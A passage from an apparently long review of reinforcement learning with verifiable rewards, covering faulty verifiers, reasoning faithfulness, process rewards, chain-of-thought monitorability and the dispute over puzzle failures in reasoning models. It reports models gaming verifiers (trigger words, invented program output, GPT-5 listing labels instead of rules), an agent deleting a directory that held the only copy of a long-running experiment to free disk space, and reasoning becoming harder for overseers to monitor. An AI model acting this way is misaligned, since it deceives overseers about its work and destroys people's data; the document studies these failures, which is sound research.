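| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

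Random errors had little effect on Qwen, but random rejections left OLMo 13.5 points lower after the same number of steps. When the verifier consistently rejected a certain format, the models learned to avoid it. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

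Consistently accepting attempts that contained "Certainly" did more damage. Once every attempt contained the word, all four attempts in a group passed, so every advantage was 0 and training stalled. This is one way training can leave errors. The Qwen model trained with this fault solved 64.3% of the questions with one attempt. With 16 attempts it solved 90.0%, close to the properly trained model's 91.0%, so it could do the sums, but training had stopped before it did them reliably.

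The word "python" was worse because models that learned to use it also wrote code for the sum and then made up the output. In one example, the model answered −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637. The verifier accepted such answers, so training reinforced this behaviour and the models lost the ability to do the task.

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

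$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^{*}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger, and $A_i^{*}$ is the advantage that attempt $i$ would get from a correct verifier. The conditional advantage is positive if attempts with the trigger are better than average. The team then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of attempts at the start and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. Accuracy levelled off at 68% in training with this trigger. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but its conditional advantage was −0.13. With this trigger, the model began repeating the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%.

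A harmful trigger may have no effect if it is rare. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of attempts and had a conditional advantage of −0.14, but the model stopped using the phrase and reached 89%. The same verifier fault can therefore ruin one model and leave another unharmed, depending on how often each produced the trigger before training.

The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the trained models did. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. The one-sided error seems to have pushed their estimates steadily in one direction.

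Using a correct verifier in one training step out of ten mostly prevented the stalls, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in one out of two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

These were simple sums with planted faults, but the pattern was the same in a 32-billion-parameter model. Gupta and Joshi describe similar outcomes with real verifiers. When a judge tended to accept generic opening phrases, 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Faulty tests for short Python programs did much less harm. They raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other problems, and accepted errors did not become more common over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it.

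### Labels instead of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that released models, including GPT-5, gave wrong answers that a check accepted. In the paper's puzzles, the model sees what cars each train has and whether the train goes east or west, and must write a logical rule that explains the direction. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead wrote only that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west.

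The usual verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks that the directions match, so it accepts the list. But the list contains no rule, so it can't be used to predict the direction of any other train.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car without changing their features, then checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to train 0, a name that no longer exists.

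The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced answers that passed the first check and failed the second. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as not trained with RLVR, produced none. GPT-5-mini gave no such answers at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 of these answers came from the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 from the harder half. Some only looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, and then named those cars.

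These comparisons can't show that RLVR caused the behaviour, because the models differ in many other ways. The team got stronger evidence by training two copies of the same base model with the Olmo 3 procedure and changing only the verifier. With the usual verifier, a gap between the scores on the two checks appeared partway through training and kept growing, but it stayed close to zero with the verifier that renamed the trains. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a small change to a verifier can remove the incentive for a particular shortcut.

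### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed when accepted errors spread. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct attempt. Attempts then fall into three groups, which are correct attempts ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected attempts ($N$). As in Bay and Yearick's formula for a GRPO update, $\bar{s}$ is the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make a group's attempts more likely. If $q$ is the share of accepted attempts that are errors, this share grows whenever

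$$(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N)+q\,\lVert\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct attempts over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct attempts. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their number. If the first term is −0.2 and the squared length in the second is 1, the share of accepted errors shrinks if it starts below 20% and grows if it starts above 20%.

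In one simulation, the results of training depended on what share of accepted attempts were errors at the start. At 10%, both the reward and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning even though the reward rose.

Nothing recorded during ordinary training can distinguish these cases. Suppose that every accepted attempt is correct in one world and some are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same rewards in both. Training then produces the same attempts, rewards and parameter updates. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record can detect accepted errors, or be guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. The proof assumes that nobody has any other information about which attempts are correct. A developer who read the answers to the train puzzles would quickly notice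 the lists, but would be using information that the verifier didn't supply.

Moya and colleagues call such an extra check an audit and propose using audits to correct the training. Their correction makes the audited errors less likely, using only changes that don't slow the overall growth of accepted attempts. Under their assumptions, correct answers then increase by the same amount as accepted errors decrease.

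In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

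The set-up made accepted errors unusually easy to learn, because the researchers used hints and had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were accepted errors. The 2.2% therefore doesn't show how often real training goes wrong, but it does show that an almost perfect reward can mean very little.

Developers can also look for faults in the verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing it, which means running it on many deliberately varied inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. Typical faults in coding tasks are running only the tests the model can see and treating printed text as evidence that a program works. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, fixing just the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the accepted errors.

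### When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

Even a verifier that always judges the answer correctly does not check the reasoning. CoT-Pass@K, described earlier, measures whether the reasoning is valid. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning and whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning.

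They call the first measure causal importance. They cut off the reasoning after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability that it gives the same answer as after the full reasoning. If $p_k$ is this probability after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ is the probability after all $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, applied here to the chances of giving and not giving that answer. If the probability is 90% from the first token to the last, the score is 0, which suggests that the model had settled on its answer before it started writing. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second half, the divergence is 0.37 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the score is about 0.18.

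The second measure is sufficiency. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. If the problem is to add the primes below 20, reasoning that lists the primes and the running totals up to 58 would pass, because GPT-4o-mini only has to add 19. Reasoning that only gives a plan to find the primes and add them up would probably fail, because without the question GPT-4o-mini doesn't know where to stop.

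A high sufficiency score doesn't show that every step is present or sound, since the other model may fill in gaps or repeat a mistake. A low score is more informative, because it means the reasoning is too vague to follow on its own.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 types of puzzles and other short tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell in 63% of cases. On a task that required transforming grids of numbers, for example, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a rough plan with no intermediate grids.

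To test whether the model needed its reasoning, the team trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the copy without reasoning scored about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

This fits the way GRPO assigns credit, since reasoning that doesn't affect the answer can deteriorate without lowering the reward. However, these were short tasks that a small model could sometimes solve without writing anything down. On a task with a hundred dependent steps, the reasoning can probably deteriorate much less before the answer suffers, because the model needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results.

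### Two ways to make the reasoning count

Yu and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the model on good examples before RLVR. They chose eight tasks on which causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to 0, including small sudokus and counting the 1s in a binary number, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write explanations as if for a student. The model learned to imitate the explanations but not the final answers. After RLVR without these examples, causal importance was about 0.05, sufficiency was below 0.1 and accuracy was about 30%. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65, and with 512, sufficiency reached about 0.75. The runs with more examples also ended with higher accuracy, roughly 50% to 63%. Some of that gain may come from learning o3-mini's methods, as in distillation.

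They also tried adding one of the two scores to the reward, which needs no examples from a stronger model:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$$

Here SR is the sufficiency score, and a weight $\alpha$ of 1 worked best. With that weight, a correct answer with clear reasoning earns 2, while a correct answer with vague reasoning earns 1, the same as a wrong answer with clear reasoning. A similar reward used causal importance instead of sufficiency. Rewarding either measure usually improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. The extra rewards didn't reliably help on tasks that the model could almost never solve, since the rewards contain no information about how to solve those tasks.

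A model could inflate its sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the reader always has the question. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after removing any restatement of the question, and still found an improvement.

### Rewards for individual steps

Neither of these scores tests whether a step is correct. A process reward does.

The simplest version compares each step with a worked solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems with several kinds of reward. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched the worked solution, with a penalty for answers that were much too long. They judged the validity of the reasoning on a sample of 45 questions:

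| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |

The process reward improved accuracy by 10 points, but the reasoning was valid less often. The paper's abstract claims it was valid more often. The model wrote long solutions in which individual calculations were right but the steps contradicted each other. Adding a small outcome reward seemed to correct this. The differences in validity are uncertain because there were only 45 questions, so 22% and 40% correspond to 10 and 18 questions. Training with a reward that was only 10% process gave 49.3% correct answers, fewer than training with the outcome reward alone.

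Most tasks have no worked solution to compare with, and a sound solution may take a different route. Developers therefore train process reward models, which estimate the quality of each step. These estimates can be too generous to well-written mistakes. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the task is to find the largest possible value of

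$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The correct answer is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. A model assumed that all four numbers must be equal and got 0.75. The rest of its argument was orderly and consistent, and the process reward model gave it 0.736, even though the unjustified assumption made the answer wrong.

To fix this, they subtract the average score of the wrong attempts in the same group. That average was 0.643, so this attempt kept a bonus of only 0.093. Wrong attempts still receive different rewards, but sounding good no longer raises their average reward. The method can also learn from groups in which every attempt fails, which ordinary GRPO can't. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% when trained on outcome rewards with twice as many attempts per question. Since the process reward model had 7 billion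 parameters, some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge.

Without such precautions, process reward models can be a worse target than the final answer. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the responses, which means much of the gain depended on style. In another experiment, a process reward model scored whole attempts, and a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%.

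### Finding the first mistake in a long run

In long tasks, a check of the outcome can also miss harm done along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded, so the run counted as solved.

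Process rewards could discourage such steps if a judge could find them. Rahman and colleagues tested this on real runs in software engineering and computer use, which averaged about 30 steps and went up to 200. People had marked the first mistake in each failed run, meaning the first action or thought that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Six frontier models then tried to find it. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs. A random guess in a run of 30 steps would be right about 3% of the time, so the judges did better than chance, but they were far too unreliable to supervise individual steps. Their accuracy fell as runs got longer.

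The task is hard for people too, and annotators sometimes disagreed about which mistaken step came first. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model called Scout on the human labels, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning, and it located mistakes better than the frontier judges. On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, picking the run that Scout rated highest from several runs at the same task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller in software engineering, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and in biology data analysis, from 50.1% to 53.2%.

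### Checking proofs

Formal proofs avoid much of this trouble, because a proof checker such as Lean's verifies every step. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement being proved means what its author intended. For example, a statement about every real number whose square is negative is trivially true, because there are no such numbers. One audit covered by Gupta and Joshi examined five sets of formal problems and reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements like this one and others that were impossible to prove. Only 398 of the findings had a mechanical proof, so the true number of faults is less certain.

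Translating ordinary questions into formal language adds another source of error. In a system that automatically translated answers before trying to prove them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. That is below the 99% for programs that compare a mathematical answer with a stored one, but a prover doesn't need a stored answer.

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a model for such proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2. The company first trained a verifier to grade proofs and point out their faults, then used the grades as rewards to train another model to write proofs. The second model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for reporting a fault than for wrongly calling a proof complete. This encourages the model to find and fix its mistakes before it finishes, which an outcome reward does only indirectly.

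However, the verifier is itself a model, and training can exploit its errors. It may also catch a smaller share of the writer's mistakes as the writer improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

Some methods go further and treat the model's own most common answer as the correct one. In one experiment, only 37% of the most common answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the most common one and so earned nothing. The rewards become less accurate later, as the model's attempts grow more alike. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. A modest amount of outside checking can prevent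 this. When researchers used the most common answer only if it could be proved in Lean, the trained models averaged 35.4% across nine tests, nearly matching the 35.6% they reached with the true answers.

### What overseers can learn from the reasoning

Developers and outside testers also read the reasoning, often with the help of another model, to catch harmful behaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended this alongside other safety methods, but warned that it may be fragile. Yu and colleagues' results show one way it can fail. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, the reasoning may leave out whatever did produce the answer.

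OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the problem is growing. It reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well overseers can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more capable.

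The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models before release, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

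This work is mainly about harmful behaviour, but the same limit applies to ordinary errors. A reader who finds no mistake in the written reasoning can't conclude that the model made none, because it may have made one in a step it didn't write down. A model may also write a faulty step and not use it.

Further training may partly restore overseers' ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, much as Yu and colleagues did during RLVR. This stage requires neither correct answers nor a monitor to train against. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward depends only on how well the reasoning matches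 the output, so it could make wrong answers easier to trace without making them less likely.

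## The dispute over puzzles that reasoning models stop solving

Reasoning models can reliably solve a small version of a puzzle but fail completely on a larger one. In June 2025, researchers at Apple presented this as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning, and critics replied that the tests were unfair. Later experiments supported the critics on one puzzle, some versions of which had no solution. But a 2025 model still failed the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when it had to write only a few moves at a time.

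### What Apple's researchers tested

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because models may have seen the problems in standard mathematics tests during training. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggests that some 2024 problems were in the training data. A puzzle can also grow without any change to its rules. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, the team used three others:

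- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand on either side of a gap and have to swap sides. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four checkers of each colour.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
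- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. All of these models are now almost two years old. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

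On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. The medium-sized puzzles are relevant to the earlier debate about pass@k. On MATH-500, the standard models caught up when given enough attempts to use the same total number of tokens, much as Yue and colleagues had found. They didn't catch up on medium-sized puzzles, which means long reasoning achieved something there that repeated short attempts did not. When Shojaee and colleagues presented the study at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they added a similar comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

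Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but close to the size at which they began to fail completely, they started to write less. They were mostly still far below the token limit. The drop was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

Giving the models an algorithm for the puzzle didn't help either. They failed at about the same size as before, which suggested that they had trouble carrying out a method as well as finding one. This is good evidence for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. It is much weaker for Checker Jumping, where the algorithm in the prompt was a general search that tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends, so the models still had to do the searching themselves.

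Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. A reply on the Alignment Forum, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, argues that people who interpret such tests often overlook mundane explanations. Critics soon proposed several explanations of this kind.

### Did the models run out of room?

A list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disk. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, 12 disks need 40,950 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, but 13 need 81,910. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

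However, the failures began at seven or eight disks, and a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models ended their answers early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would leave an unfinished list of correct moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. At eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

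Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials. Programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and probably in training data. The test shows that the models could describe the method in code, but not that they could carry it out for hundreds of moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of answer length more directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. They ran the test ten times for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. It also wrote less per request on puzzles too large for it to solve, so the prospect of a very long answer can't fully explain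 the shorter reasoning in Apple's study.

Two copies of the model taking turns did worse than one, and began to have trouble at four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Unlike the single model, they kept writing at length on puzzles they couldn't solve.

Answer length is therefore not the main cause of the failures at eight disks. But the model still has to make 255 correct moves in a row, regardless of how many requests they are split across, so occasional errors could add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the failures this way, and *LEAD* (2026) compares ways of splitting such puzzles into steps.

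Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random sampling as a source of slips by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely token. R1 then failed completely at eight disks, whereas with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of attempts at eight disks and failed completely at nine. Random sampling therefore wasn't the main problem, but the experiment doesn't rule out slips in general, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

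### River crossings with no solution

In Apple's version of River Crossing, the boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger numbers. A two-seat boat can take at most three pairs across without breaking the rule, and a three-seat boat can take at most five. A boat with four seats can take any number. All of Apple's puzzles with six or more pairs were therefore impossible, and a model still scored zero for correctly identifying a puzzle as impossible.

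After Lawsen pointed out the mistake, Shojaee and colleagues limited their revised analysis to five pairs or fewer and replied that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. The first error could come as early as the fourth crossing. The same Claude model almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment using only solvable versions of the puzzle, with 2 to 100 pairs and ten attempts at each version. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, and it had little trouble with two-seat boats. It succeeded least often with four and five pairs and a three-seat boat, where it also wrote the most.

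Much of the apparent failure in River Crossing therefore came from the choice of puzzles. That choice doesn't explain the failures at three pairs, since those puzzles were solvable. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used a different model from the ones Apple tested, so their results don't show whether the models in Apple's study failed because of the test conditions or because they were weaker.

### Why a longer puzzle can be easier

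If the boat has four seats, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Partners always stay together, so this never breaks the rule. For 100 pairs, it takes 99 trips out and 98 back, or 197 crossings, and every round trip follows the same steps.

Two pairs don't fit in a three-seat boat, so partners have to separate, and many moves leave an actor with a rival agent. Five pairs can still cross in 11 trips. In one solution, a complete pair goes back on the sixth trip, which looks like lost progress. The solution to the 100-pair puzzle is about 18 times as long, but it only requires a model to repeat a pattern, while the five-pair puzzle requires a search.

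Five pairs is also the largest number that can cross in a three-seat boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the puzzle to other search problems in which the hardest cases lie near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable. Near that boundary, only a few sequences of moves work, and one poor choice can rule them all out.

The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution but needs no search. A player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Lawsen therefore argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. This is a good reason not to compare different puzzles by length, but it doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, because an easy choice at every step should make the puzzle easier to finish.

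Lawsen also quotes a Blocks World prompt that asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding a valid solution is easy, but finding the shortest one is much harder when there are many blocks. A model that followed the prompt could therefore be working on a harder problem than the one it was scored on.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that familiarity also matters. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise, while large River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. Familiarity and the amount of search could both contribute, but these experiments can't separate their effects because the models' training data is not public.

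### What tools change

The models in Apple's study had to write out every move, although many AI systems can run programs. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that the study had therefore measured this restriction rather than a limit of the models' reasoning. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve a river-crossing puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and in some attempts it wrongly concluded that the puzzle was impossible.

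Using Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved this puzzle. They usually wrote a breadth-first search, a program that explores every position reachable in one crossing, then those reachable in two, and so on. Ten people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in at most 2,048 ways, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

For 20 pairs there are about 2.2 trillion arrangements, which makes a full search impractical. GPT-4o made a plausible but faulty plan, used Python to carry it out, and gave an invalid answer. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but it simulated the plan, found the error, and solved the puzzle by switching to a method that kept pairs together.

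These were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often either model succeeds. The 20-pair puzzle also used a four-seat boat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the four-seat version with 100 pairs without using tools. The five-pair puzzle is better evidence that tools help, since o4-mini failed it without Python but solved it with Python.

Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban by saying they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. Programs for these puzzles are well known, so running one would reveal little about whether a model can follow a long chain of steps. The ban makes sense for that purpose, and it makes the results more relevant to errors in written reasoning. But someone who needs a task done is better off letting the model use a program if one can do it.

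Some tools leave the difficult part to the model. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave models a tool for the Tower of Hanoi that moved one disk at a time. It blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks, but they still had to choose each move.

With this tool, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 got stuck in loops and began to fail on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. At eight disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, it repeated its previous moves about 40% of the time, even though it could see the full history. This may be because a model writing the whole solution can reproduce a familiar sequence, but with the tool it has to choose moves in positions it has rarely seen.

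This suggests that losing track of the disks is not the only cause of failure. The evidence is limited, because each result came from a single run and the models using the tool were apparently the standard versions, without extended reasoning. The experiment doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues, because a Python program can choose all the moves, while this tool only carried out moves the model had chosen.

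### Newer models and more puzzles

Newer models do better, but their success still falls sharply as puzzles get harder. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, with five or more levels of difficulty. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and the oldest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Average success fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels.

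Different models did best on different puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logic formulas up to level 6 but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved a Rubik's Cube at level 6. At level 5, no model solved a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs.

Some of these results should be read with caution. On Sudoku, only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved even the easiest level. Models had to give the grid as a string of 81 digits, and any formatting mistake counted as a failure, so formatting may explain some of the failures. In Checker Jumping, the verification procedure tests whether a jump passes over another checker but not whether that checker is the other colour, so it can accept illegal solutions.

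Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop in success as a sign that models rely on pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. That inference doesn't hold for the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant chance of error per move would produce a steep drop.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used 21 kinds of grid puzzle from a popular collection, with five puzzles of each kind at each of four difficulty levels. They tested GPT-5 and three models with openly available weights, including Kimi K2:

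| Difficulty | GPT-5, solved | GPT-5, average tokens | Kimi K2, solved | Kimi K2, average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,154 | 77.1% | 10,602 |
| Human easy | 69.5% | 10,180 | 56.2% | 29,714 |
| Human normal | 58.1% | 17,274 | 41.0% | 43,751 |
| Human hard | 5.7% | 19,862 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

At the hardest level, GPT-5 solved six of 105 puzzles. Kimi K2 solved one, using about three times as many tokens. Both models wrote more at every step up in difficulty, so the decline in output seen in Apple's study does not always accompany failure.

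To see where the extra tokens went, Berdoz and colleagues broke the reasoning of the three open models into individual claims, such as which number belongs in a certain cell. They linked each claim to the earlier claims it relied on. They then measured how much of the reasoning was concentrated on a few claims:

$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{v} m_v \log m_v$$

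Here $|V|$ is the number of claims in the reasoning and $|C^*|$ is the number needed to state the solution. The share $m_v$ measures how much of the logical flow passes through claim $v$, if the flow starts at claims that rely on no others and splits evenly at every branch. Suppose the reasoning contains 400 claims and the solution needs 20. Then $\eta$ is 1 if the flow is spread evenly over 20 claims, about 0.54 if it is spread evenly over 80, and 0 if it is spread evenly over all 400.

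Among solved puzzles, $\eta$ had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05). Longer reasoning tended to contain more checking relative to the steps that led to the solution (correlation 0.53). In Tents, a puzzle about placing tents on a grid, failed attempts had an average $\eta$ less than half that of solved ones, and their first mistake came earlier. This doesn't show whether scattered reasoning caused the mistakes, since an early mistake can also lead a model to try many wrong paths.

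A puzzle from a popular collection may resemble examples in the training data. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reduces this problem with DeepRD, a set of 2,220 generated problems and a program that can produce more at any level of complexity. In some problems, the model must say whether two points in a network are connected. Others express the same kind of network as rules with invented words, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and the model must write a proof by finding a path through the network. The models can't have memorised these facts, and they still do well only up to a certain complexity.

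### Where the thresholds lie now

In tests, several models from 2025 stopped solving the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. The results for GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are reported by difficulty level, so they don't translate directly into a number of disks. All of these puzzle tests are older than GPT-6 Astra and the other models of autumn 2026, whose threshold could be much higher. In these tests, the same model could fail a short puzzle and solve a much longer one, so a single threshold for "reasoning" would be misleading.

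Developers could probably raise the threshold for a particular puzzle through RLVR, because programs can generate these puzzles at any size and check solutions instantly. Since GRPO gets no signal from puzzles that the model never solves, training would have to start with puzzles near the threshold and increase their size gradually.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses a modified version of DeepRD to train models to give the next step of a proof without written reasoning. The problems require looking further ahead as training progresses, and the models eventually stop improving. Models that can write down intermediate steps may get further, but a higher score on a puzzle they have trained on would be weak evidence that they can handle other long tasks.

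## How small slips add up over many steps

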